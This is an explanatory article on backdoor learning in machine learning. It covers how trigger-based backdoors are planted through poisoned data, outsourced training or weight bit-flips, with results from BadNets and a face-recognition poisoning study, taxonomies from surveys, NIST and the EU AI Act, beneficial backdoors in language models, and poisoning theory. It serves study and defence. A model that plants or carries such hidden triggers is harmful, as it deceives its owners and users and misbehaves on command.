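# Backdoor learning in trustworthy machine learning and its relation to adversarial robustness and data integrity

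## Backdoors, adversarial examples and poisoned data

Backdoor learning is the study of hidden behaviours, called backdoors, that attackers plant in machine learning models. A model with a backdoor works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or a certain phrase in a text. Researchers study how attackers plant backdoors, how defenders can find them, and how to repair affected models. The field is related to adversarial robustness and data integrity. Adversarial robustness concerns models that fail on inputs altered at the time of use, which is also when a backdoor causes harm. Data integrity concerns the state of the data from which a model learns, and attackers plant many backdoors by tampering with that data.

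These problems all concern trustworthy machine learning, which aims to build models that people can rely on as well as models that score well on average. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists secure, robust and resilient operation among the critical elements of trustworthy AI. A road-sign reader that is right 95% of the time does not meet that standard if somebody can make it wrong at will. The catalogue also notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs often used in modern cryptography, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

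### How a classifier learns

Much of the evidence on backdoors comes from classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Developers build it from a training set, D, of many example inputs x, each paired with its correct label y. A training procedure, A, adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside it, which may number in the millions, so that its answers on D agree more closely with the labels. The resulting classifier is f = A(D), and f(x) is the label it gives to x.

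A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers test it on a set of labelled examples held out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of this test set that it gets right. Backdoor researchers call this clean accuracy because the test set contains only ordinary inputs. It is a fair estimate of the model's performance in use as long as the inputs there resemble the test set, but an attacker can supply inputs that differ from it.

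### Three kinds of attack in one notation

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered at test time, usually slightly, so that an already trained model gets it wrong. The attacker leaves D and f alone and looks for a small change δ to the input:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on that size. For an image, the budget might allow every pixel to shift by a few shades, too little for a person to notice. Attackers usually compute a new δ for each input. A single δ that causes errors on many inputs is called a universal perturbation. The search for δ is easiest with white-box access, which includes the model's full weights and architecture. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs altered within the budget to be as hard as possible for the current version of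 the model.

Data poisoning works from the other end. The attacker adds or alters training examples, which turns D into D′, and then has no need to touch x at all:

f′ = A(D′), with f′(x) ≠ y for the inputs x that the attacker cares about

Those inputs may be one person's photographs or every input the model receives. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on spam filters in which the attacker gets messages full of ordinary business words into the training set as spam, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has added or altered. In dirty-label poisoning, those examples carry wrong labels, so a person inspecting the data may spot them. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct.

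A backdoor needs a trigger function G, which takes any input and returns the same input with the trigger added, and usually a target label t:

f′(x) = y for ordinary inputs, and f′(G(x)) = t

In the most common version, the attacker applies G to some training examples, labels them t, and lets the owner train on the result. Later the attacker applies G to a new input, and the model outputs t. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An attacker with more access can also produce f′ without poisoned data, by tampering with the training procedure or writing the weights directly. The route by which the backdoor enters is called its installation channel. Backdoors and data poisoning overlap only partly, and surveys and standards disagree about the boundaries.

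The formulas for backdoors and adversarial examples are similar, since both involve an altered input and a wrong answer. Goldblum and colleagues stress that backdoors differ in that a single trigger is meant to work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. Universal perturbations can also work on many inputs, and some adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, but Goldblum and colleagues judged such attacks less effective.

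### A worked example

According to *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), researchers usually judge a backdoor by two measures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the measures work.

A company has 50,000 training images in ten classes, one of which is "cat". An attacker stamps a small mark on 500 of the images from other classes and relabels them "cat". The poisoning rate is 500 / 50,000, or 1%. The company trains its classifier and tries it on 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class. The classifier labels 9,420 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 94.2%.

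The attacker now adds the mark to the 9,000 test images that do not show cats, and the classifier labels 8,910 of them "cat". The attack success rate is 8,910 / 9,000, or 99%. The rate excludes the 1,000 cat images because "cat" is the correct label for them with or without the mark, so including them would inflate the rate.

The classifier's 94.2% test accuracy gives the company no reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose the same classifier, trained on clean data, would have scored 94.3%. The gap is ten images in 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. This is too small to be meaningful, because the random choice of test images gives the score a standard error of about 0.23 points (√(0.942 × 0.058 / 10,000)). One marked image in the test set would have changed the score by at most 0.01 points. If every test image had carried the mark, accuracy would have fallen to 10.9% or lower, because the classifier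 would have correctly labelled only the 1,000 cats and at most 90 other images. But the company does not know the mark and has no reason to try it. A larger test set from the same source would measure accuracy on ordinary images more precisely but would not reveal the backdoor.

### The experiments of 2017

Poisoning attacks predate the deep neural networks that made backdoors a separate research topic. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Goldblum and colleagues credit two 2017 papers with the first successful backdoors in modern deep networks.

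*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and accepts the trained network if it reaches a set accuracy on examples held back for testing. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether the original network could learn both to perform its normal task and to detect the trigger, with changes only to its weights.

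Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard practice set of handwritten digits, on which a network trained on clean data was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is dark in every normal image. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A more demanding version, meant to make the network read every triggered digit as the next digit up, failed on 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly better than the clean network's 0.50%. Some filters in the backdoored network's first layer responded to the trigger and apparently to nothing else. The attack worked with triggered images making up 10% of the training set, a large share compared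 with the attacks that soon followed.

Misreading a digit does little harm, so "BadNets" also tested the attack on 8,612 images of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and the aim was to make the model classify stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average (%) | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs (%) | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
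|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Backdoor, bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Backdoor, flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is true for the square and flower triggers, but with the bomb it fell by 2.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell more than the average in all three backdoored networks, by as much as 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have questioned the drop, but would naturally have suspected poor training.

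A sticker could confuse even a network with no backdoor, so a second attack on the signs compared a clean network with a backdoored one trained to give any wrong answer when the yellow square was present. Adding the square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%, so the sticker by itself explains only a small part of the effect. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work on a physical sign, but not how often it would.

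In their last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested transfer learning, in which a user retrains part of a finished network for a related task. They retrained the last layers of the backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean original. On signs with the trigger it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the clean network, so the backdoor survived but was much weaker. The 25% drop reported in their abstract comes from a version in which they amplified twentyfold the neurons that respond to the trigger. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also made the backdoor easier to notice, because accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

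Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, but argued that a backdoor relies on the intended function of a network, which is to recognise properties of an input and respond to them. They did not test this argument experimentally.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a far weaker attacker, who can only slip a few images into the training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and counted an answer only if the system was more than 85% confident of it.

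In the smallest attack, the attacker took a photograph of one person, added faint noise to make five slightly different copies, and labelled the copies with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained system gave that name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. Five poisoned images in 600,000 were enough to create the backdoor, but it is very narrow because only near-copies of one picture trigger it.

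A trigger that anybody can wear requires more poisoned images. With medium-sized glasses pasted onto the faces, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. Chen and colleagues then made the glasses almost transparent in the training images, so that a person checking the data would hardly see them, and used fully visible glasses only at test time. Purple sunglasses still passed 90% with 57 images, but large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25% and needed several hundred images to succeed. With 577 images, every pattern they tried was above 90%. The choice of trigger can therefore matter as much as the number of poisoned images.

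Fifty-seven images give a poisoning rate of about 0.01% across the whole collection, but the average person in it had roughly 470 pictures, so 57 more under one name would make up about a tenth of that person's training images.

Real glasses worked less consistently than pasted ones. Five volunteers posed at five angles in actual sunglasses and reading glasses. With the sunglasses, two volunteers fooled the system in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, but the other three did not do so even after 200.

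These experiments used image networks that are small by present standards, and their results can't be used to estimate how many poisoned documents it would take to backdoor a language model. Much newer work addresses that question. Their design has remained relevant, however. Li and colleagues wrote in 2020 that almost all later poisoning-based attacks built on the BadNets method, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues listed backdoor poisoning as a threat to both predictive models, which sort and score, and generative models, which produce text or images.

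### Who controls what

The two papers differ most in their assumptions about what the attacker can tamper with. Li and colleagues distinguish three situations, in which the user gets the data, the training or the finished model from an outside source. In the table below, the inference pipeline means every step between input and answer, such as resizing or filtering a photograph before it enters the model.

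| The user takes from outside | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set | The training set, the training procedure, the model and the inference pipeline |
| Training | The training set and the training procedure | The trained model and the inference pipeline |
| A finished model | The training set, the training procedure and the model | The inference pipeline, and the model if its files are available |

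Users who train their own model on outside data have the most options for defence, because they can clean the data, change the training or inspect the result. A user who rents training from a cloud platform cannot see what the platform did with the data, but can fine-tune the returned model on a small clean dataset of their own. A user who can only query a finished model through an online interface can do little beyond filtering its inputs. An attack that needs only the data works in all three situations, because the attacker also controls the data in the other two. A defence designed for the third situation needs only the inference pipeline, so all three users can apply it.

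Chen and colleagues studied outside data. Gu and colleagues studied outside training and, with the Swedish signs, a finished model. Their dishonest trainer had even more freedom than the table allows, since it could also set the weights by hand as long as it kept the architecture the user ordered. In practice they only poisoned the training set, but in some of the digit experiments they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn properly. Someone who only supplies data cannot do that, so the digit results do not fully carry over to this weaker attacker, for whom the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues.

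Data integrity is the assurance that training data match their description and that nobody has altered them without authority. Goldblum and colleagues contrast ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders out, with machine learning, where people build large datasets from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An attacker may only have to publish corrupted files and wait for a program to collect them. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the word integrity to a model's predictions. They class both adversarial examples and backdoors as integrity violations, meaning that the predictions serve the attacker's purpose. This kind of violation can occur even when the training data are intact, since adversarial examples can fool honestly trained models.

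Pretrained models raise the same problem as data. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which in 2017 was the most popular public collection of such models and held 39 of them. Collections like this can publish a hash for each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that users can check that they have received the right file. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned this, and Gu and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that somebody forgot to change the hash after an update. Another 22 entries had no hash. Even a correct hash offers limited protection, because an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish a valid hash with it, and the check then confirms only that the user has the file the attacker uploaded.

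## How surveys, standards and law separate the attacks

Li and colleagues compare backdoor attacks with attacks that use adversarial examples and with two kinds of data poisoning. Classical poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy on new inputs. Advanced poisoning preserves overall accuracy but makes the model misclassify a few unaltered inputs that the attacker chose in advance.

| Attack | Goal | Claimed cause | Control of training | Control of inference |
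|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Errors on triggered inputs, normal behaviour otherwise | Excessive learning ability | Yes | No |
| Adversarial | Errors on altered inputs, normal behaviour otherwise | Models and people behave differently | No | Repeated queries to the model |
| Classical poisoning | Low accuracy on new inputs | Training is sensitive to changes in the data | Training set only | No |
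| Advanced poisoning | Errors on a few chosen, unaltered inputs, normal behaviour otherwise | Excessive learning ability | Training set only | No |

Backdoor and adversarial attacks have the same goal here, so they can differ only in the other columns. Li and colleagues claim that the attacks differ in who controls training, in whether the attacker knows the alteration beforehand or has to compute it from the model, and in what causes the failure. These distinctions fit BadNets and ordinary adversarial examples, but they fit less well when attackers combine the two methods.

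### Control of training

Li and colleagues say that a backdoor attacker does not control inference, the stage at which a finished model answers new inputs, while Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks require control of test data. By "control", Li and colleagues mean the ability to query the model many times or change the steps around it, whereas Vassilev and colleagues mean the ability to put something into an input, for example by sticking a note on a stop sign. A backdoor attacker usually has to place the trigger in an input but does not need to query the model.

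In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something that already occurs in ordinary scenes, so the attacker does not have to add it. Li and colleagues give the example of an attacker who assigns a chosen label to all training images of green cars, or of cars with racing stripes. The trained model then misclassifies new, unedited photographs of such cars.

The training column has a larger problem, because some attackers install a backdoor after training has ended. Li and colleagues credit Dumford and colleagues with the first such attack, which searched through altered versions of a finished model's weights. Rakin and colleagues instead flipped individual bits of the weights in a computer's memory. They needed to flip 84 of 88 million bits to attack ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Other attackers add a small malicious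 network to the finished one or replace a narrow part of it. None of these attacks requires poisoning the owner's training data.

*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) brings the two fields closer still. The attacker in that paper looks for new weights w′ near the original weights w:

‖w′ − w‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ∞ means that ε limits the largest change to any single weight. Researchers often limit changes to the pixels of an adversarial example in the same way. Ordinary rounding can hide such changes to the weights, because weights also shift when a user moves a model to different hardware or software. In the paper's example, a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ changes by about 33% when a device stores it in 8 bits instead of 16. The attacker still uses training examples that carry the trigger, so this method combines poisoned data with a small change to the weights.

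These cases support a narrower criterion based on whether the attacker has changed the model. A backdoor attacker changes it, whether through poisoned data, outsourced training or bit flips. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) also notes that an adversarial attacker leaves the model unchanged.

It also explains why the usual definitions overlap. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment. A stop sign with a trigger fits that definition. In this broad sense, most triggered inputs are adversarial examples for a model that someone has prepared to respond to them.

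One attack in the survey by Li and colleagues fits the narrower criterion but does not fit the definition of a backdoor well. Guo and colleagues hid a second task in a network's weights and activated it by rearranging the weights in a secret order. The attacker tampers with the model, but nothing in the input activates the hidden task.

### Triggers that the attacker computes

Li and colleagues write that a backdoor attacker knows the trigger beforehand, whereas an adversarial attacker has to compute a change to the input from the model's outputs. They add that this takes many queries, so adversarial attacks often cannot happen in real time.

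Universal perturbations are an exception. Vassilev and colleagues report that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one from a sample of images, and that it worked on most other images and carried over to networks with different architectures. After computing the pattern once, the attacker can add it to each new image immediately, as with a backdoor trigger. An attacker can also compute adversarial examples on a substitute model without ever querying the target.

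Real attackers do not always compute their adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In that study, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

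The claim also fails for some backdoor attacks, because the attacker computes the trigger. Li and colleagues describe such attacks elsewhere in their survey. Liu and colleagues designed a trigger to activate important neurons in a network as strongly as possible. Others used a universal perturbation, reasoning that a pattern that already pushes most images towards the target class would make an effective trigger. Such triggers often work poorly on models other than the one they were designed for.

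A formula that Li and colleagues use for poisoning-based backdoors shows how close the two attacks are. In simplified form, the attacker chooses a trigger pattern p and weights w to make this sum as small as possible:

R_s(w) + λ₁ R_b(p, w) + λ₂ R_p(p)

R_s is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. R_b is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does not give the attacker's label, so it equals one minus the attack success rate. R_p is the share of triggered images that a person or a program would detect. λ₁ and λ₂ represent how much the attacker cares about success and concealment, respectively.

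In BadNets, the attacker fixes p in advance, sets λ₂ to zero and finds w by training. With an optimised trigger, the attacker searches for both p and w. If w instead stays fixed at the weights of a clean model, the attacker cannot affect R_s and searches only for p, which gives a universal perturbation aimed at one label. The same sum therefore describes both backdoor attacks and universal perturbations, and they again differ in whether the attacker has changed the model.

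A trigger that began as a universal perturbation may already fool a clean model some of the time, in which case its attack success rate on the backdoored model overstates the effect of the poisoning. Researchers can correct for this by also testing the trigger on a clean model, as Gu and colleagues did with their yellow square. The comparison matters because some clean models do respond to trigger-like patterns.

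Some newer backdoors do not meet Goldblum and colleagues' condition that a single trigger should work on any input. Li and colleagues credit Nguyen and colleagues with the first sample-specific backdoor, in which each image carries a different trigger. That attack required control over the training procedure, but a later one needed only poisoned data and used triggers that people could not see.

The appearance of an input is no better as a guide to the type of attack. Chen and colleagues used glasses as the trigger for a poisoned face recognition system. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Sharif and colleagues, who printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or impersonate somebody else without tampering with the model. Someone who saw only the glasses could not tell which attack was under way. To find out, an investigator would have to test the same glasses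 on a clean model trained for the same task.

### What causes the failure

Li and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to differences in how models and people behave. They attribute backdoors to excessive learning ability, which lets a network learn a link between trigger and label as well as its normal task. They give the same cause for advanced poisoning, so that cause cannot distinguish backdoors from poisoned data in general.

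Clean-label backdoors need both a gap between human and model perception and a network that can learn an extra rule. Because the labels are correct, a network can learn them from the ordinary content of the images and ignore the trigger. Turner and colleagues, who made the first attack of this kind, therefore altered the images first, using adversarial perturbations or a generative model. This made the ordinary content less useful to the network, which then learned the trigger instead, while a person would still accept the label. Li and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors usually succeed less well than those with wrong labels, and Vassilev and colleagues report that they typically take more poisoned examples.

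The word "excessive" is also hard to define. Li and colleagues do not measure how much learning ability a network needs for its normal task, so nobody can say how much is excess. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a model has to memorise training labels to reach nearly optimal accuracy on new data. If that holds for the network's normal task, part of the ability that lets it learn a trigger also helps it perform that task.

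The two causes may not be distinct. Vassilev and colleagues mention that adversarial examples may exist because models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception. They also cite Khaddaj and colleagues, who argue that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. If a trigger is another feature that predicts a label, it could exploit the same weakness as an adversarial example. Li and colleagues' account of the causes is therefore a hypothesis and does not work as a definition.

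### The border with data poisoning

Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from advanced poisoning by the trigger, since advanced poisoning has none and affects only a few specific inputs. Subpopulation poisoning is hard to classify this way. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as an attack on a group of inputs that share certain features, and the attacker does not alter the inputs at test time. If the shared feature is the green paint on a car, the attack is nearly the same as a semantic backdoor. The two may differ in whether the attacker can produce the shared feature at will. An attacker can drive a green car past a camera, but cannot change the age of the patients whose records a hospital's model reads.

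The smallest attack by Chen and colleagues is also a borderline case. Only near-copies of one photograph triggered it, so it resembles advanced poisoning with some tolerance for noise.

Classical poisoning is easier to distinguish from a backdoor attack because the owner can see accuracy fall on a held-out test set. A backdoor escapes this check only if its trigger is rare in ordinary inputs, a condition that Vassilev and colleagues include in their glossary. If 3% of a company's test photographs showed green cars, a backdoor triggered by green cars could lower clean accuracy by up to three percentage points, which might prompt an investigation.

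### Sorting attacks by stage

*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, starts from the life cycle of a model, which their 2023 preprint divides into five stages. The survey, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026, covers backdoors, adversarial examples and a separate family that they call weight attacks.

| Stage | Attacks that the preprint mainly discusses there |
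|---|---|
| Before training | Backdoors from poisoned data |
| Training | Backdoors from an attacker who controls training |
| After training | Weight attacks that modify parameters |
| Deployment | Weight attacks that flip bits in memory |
| Inference | Adversarial examples |

Backdoors and weight attacks also involve the inference stage, when the attacker uses the altered model. Wu and colleagues call the first stage "pre-training", meaning the time before training begins. Vassilev and colleagues use the same word for the first part of training itself, when a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of data, so someone reading both could easily misplace an attack.

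The preprint defines the whole field by three conditions: the change to the input or the weights should be stealthy, predictions on ordinary inputs should still agree with human judgement, and predictions on adversarial inputs should disagree with it. The attacker alters the input, the weights or both to satisfy these conditions as well as possible. An adversarial example is the case in which only the input changes.

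A strict reading of this definition excludes classical poisoning, because a model with low accuracy on ordinary inputs violates the second condition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition depends on how one defines stealth. For example, the stickers in BadNets were visible, but a driver might not find them suspicious.

Classifying attacks by stage also separates attacks that Li and colleagues group together. They call a backdoor inserted into a finished model by flipping bits a "non-poisoning backdoor attack", while the stage table lists it as a weight attack. Vassilev and colleagues call direct changes to a trained model "model poisoning", even if the training data are clean. All three labels are defensible because the first describes the resulting behaviour, the second the part of the system that changed, and the third the attacker's capability.

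Stages are useful for planning a defence. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the same five stages. A defence can act at a different stage from the attack, so an owner who missed poisoned data can still inspect the trained model or filter its inputs. The 2026 survey concludes that isolated defences are not enough against attacks coordinated over several stages. That is plausible, but a survey of separate attacks cannot establish how often a combined attack would succeed.

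### Sorting attacks by harm

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models first by the attacker's objective. Besides integrity violations, they list availability breakdowns, which prevent people from getting timely and reliable service, and privacy compromises, which reveal restricted information. They then consider what the attacker can control, which may be training data, labels, the model, test inputs, source code or only the ability to send queries. NIST also gives each attack an identifier in the catalogue's index, but according to a June 2025 notice, the index's first page contains an error, so the main text is a safer guide.

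Classing backdoors as integrity violations suits attacks that change a label, but a backdoor can also make a model slow or expensive to run. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers backdoors that raise a model's energy use, and attacks that keep a language model from ending its answer. A triggered input can receive a correct answer and still cause harm. The definition f′(G(x)) = t is too narrow for such cases, because the attacker wants to increase computation and may not care about the label.

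The latency survey separates the route of an attack from the resource it exhausts. The route determines which defences can detect the attack, and the resource determines which controls can limit the damage. A filter for unusual inputs may find nothing if the cause is in the model's weights. A limit on answer length, enforced outside the model, still stops a language model that an attacker has altered to keep generating text, even if nobody knows how the attacker got in.

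### The European law

The EU AI Act has a much shorter list. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require measures, where appropriate, against threats including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. It describes data poisoning as an attack on the training set, model poisoning as an attack on pretrained components used in training, and adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake.

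This list has no separate entry for backdoors. A BadNets-style poisoned dataset would count as data poisoning, and a backdoored network that a company downloads and trains further would count as model poisoning. The Act's "model poisoning" is narrower than NIST's because it covers only components used in training. Flipping bits in a finished system to plant a backdoor fits none of the three descriptions well, although Article 15 also has a general requirement that systems resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs. A company that prepared one defence for each named attack could therefore overlook a backdoor planted after training.

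### Two meanings of integrity

Integrity can refer to a model's outputs or to its data, and checking one does not verify the other. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that owners clean a dataset first and then protect it with integrity attestation, a verifiable record that nobody has changed the data since. The order matters because attesting a dataset that already contains poisoned examples helps preserve them.

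Even a clean dataset with a valid record may not guarantee a model without a backdoor. Li and colleagues mention an attack in which Shumailov and colleagues installed a backdoor by manipulating only the order in which the network saw its training examples. The examples themselves were unchanged, so checking every file would not have revealed the attack. The owner would also have to verify the training run to rule it out.

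Conversely, data can lose their integrity without causing a violation in the model. An attacker may add too few examples to have an effect, or the model's owner may have planted the trigger on purpose.

### Backdoors for useful purposes

In 2018, Adi and colleagues proposed planting a backdoor as an ownership mark. A developer who suspects theft can query another company's model with the secret trigger and check for the expected response. Li and colleagues report a later finding that the mark can fail, because stealing the model may change or remove the backdoor. They also list uses of backdoors for privacy and robustness. Users can mark their own data with a trigger and later test whether a company deleted that data's influence on a model. Defenders can plant a "trapdoor" that attracts the search for adversarial examples, which makes the resulting examples easier to detect. Differential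 privacy, a method from privacy research, is a possible defence against poisoning because it limits how much any single training record can affect a model, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may lower accuracy.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, extend the idea to language models. They describe a beneficial backdoor by a trigger T, an activation test A and a useful behaviour U:

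f_B4G(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

The test A returns 1 when the trigger is present. The formula is the same as for a harmful backdoor, except that U replaces the attacker's label. The benchmark covers four uses: refusing harmful requests, choosing a writing style, giving access to restricted answers, and marking the model so it can be identified. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that such backdoors worked reliably, resisted tampering and preserved normal performance in four open models. The models had 7 to 13 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

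They also argue that beneficial triggers are typically transparent and easy to audit. This is less convincing for ownership marks, which use secret triggers, and for access control, where a trigger works like a password that anybody who learns it can use. An outside inspector who finds a secret trigger can't tell from the model alone whether it is a mark or an attack, and would have to know who planted it and whether the owner agreed. An ownership mark is also useful only if it survives further training, and the same durability makes a harmful backdoor hard to remove.

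### Questions for experiments

Classifying an attack can establish what the attacker changed, at which stage, and which checks could have detected it, but only experiments can show whether a defence against one attack helps against another. Li and colleagues cite mixed results for backdoor and adversarial attacks. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training may increase the risk from backdoors. Hong and colleagues limited the influence of individual training examples and added noise during training, which prevented the backdoor and also made the model more robust to targeted adversarial attacks.

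## What theory says about poisoned training data

Li and colleagues attributed backdoors to excessive learning ability but did not say how much ability is excessive. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined a measure of this excess, memorization capacity, for binary classifiers. They proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor with mislabelled training data exactly when memorization capacity is greater than zero.

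### The formal setting

A rule h* determines the true label of every input, +1 or −1. Ordinary inputs, including the clean training examples, come from a distribution P. The owner picks a classifier from a fixed family H, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and requires only that it make no errors on the training set. H contains h*, so at least one classifier in H always meets this requirement when the data are clean.

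The attacker chooses a target label t and a trigger function G from a permitted set. A permitted trigger may be visible, but it must not change the true label of ordinary inputs. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The attacker draws m ordinary inputs whose true label is not t, adds the trigger, labels them t and puts them in the training set. This is dirty-label poisoning, so the theory does not cover clean-label attacks. The attacker knows P and h*. The owner knows the set of permitted triggers but not which one the attacker chose.

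For the attack to succeed, some classifier in H must fit the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, so that the training error does not reveal the attack. The classifier that the owner ends up with, f′, must also very probably satisfy

Pr[f′(G(x)) = t, given h*(x) ≠ t] ≥ 1 − β

This means the attack success rate must be at least 1 − β, however many clean examples the owner has. If the owner has enough, f′ will also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

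### Memorization capacity

Some inputs never occur in ordinary use, such as photographs with the attacker's mark in one corner. A classifier can label them in any way without losing clean accuracy. Memorization capacity is the largest number k of non-overlapping groups of such inputs that the owner's family of classifiers, H, can label freely. This means that for each of the 2ᵏ ways of assigning +1 and −1 to the groups, H contains a classifier that gives every group its assigned label and agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

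The groups that matter for a backdoor are those the attacker can create by adding one permitted trigger to all inputs outside the target class. If the capacity for these groups is at least 1, an attack exists. If it is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target.

If the capacity is zero, every attack fails. Suppose a classifier assigns the label t to inputs containing the trigger. If such inputs also occur in ordinary use, the classifier mislabels them and loses clean accuracy. If they do not, the classifier has labelled a group of irrelevant inputs arbitrarily, which is impossible when the capacity is zero.

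The capacity depends on the data as well as the classifier. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers whose boundary passes through a fixed point, on data that fill a convex region. The capacity is zero in this case, because any shift of the boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes 3 times along the line, and the owner's classifier may change its label up to 9 times. Memorizing the wrong label for one exact number takes two changes, one on each side, so the classifier can use its 6 spare changes to memorize 3 such numbers.

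An attacker needs a number of poisoned examples on the order of

m ≈ (VC(H) + log(1/q)) / β

Here q is the accepted chance that the attack fails, and VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the same m poisoned examples suffice even if the owner keeps adding clean data and the poisoning rate falls towards zero. This agrees with the attacks by Chen and colleagues, who needed only a few images among 600,000. However, fewer than m examples may suffice, because the formula gives a number that is enough for any training method that reaches zero error. For large networks, the VC dimension is also too large for the formula to give a useful estimate.

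### A linear classifier worked through

In a simple example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In clean data, x₁ lies between 1 and 3 for the label +1 and between −3 and −1 for the label −1, and x₂ is always 0, like a corner pixel that is black in every photograph. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs its sign. To classify clean data correctly, w₁ must be positive, but w₂ can have any value because x₂ is always 0.

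The attacker wants the label +1, and the trigger adds 1 to x₂. A poisoned example therefore has a negative x₁, x₂ = 1 and the label +1. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6 fit everything:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true label +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Ordinary, true label −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| The same input with the trigger | −3 | 1 | 3 | +1 |

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are both 100%. Any w₂ greater than 3w₁ would give the same result. If the attacker's examples happened to contain no x₁ below −2.5, the owner could end up with w₂ = 2.6, and the trigger would fail on inputs near −3. This is why the attacker needs more examples for a higher success rate.

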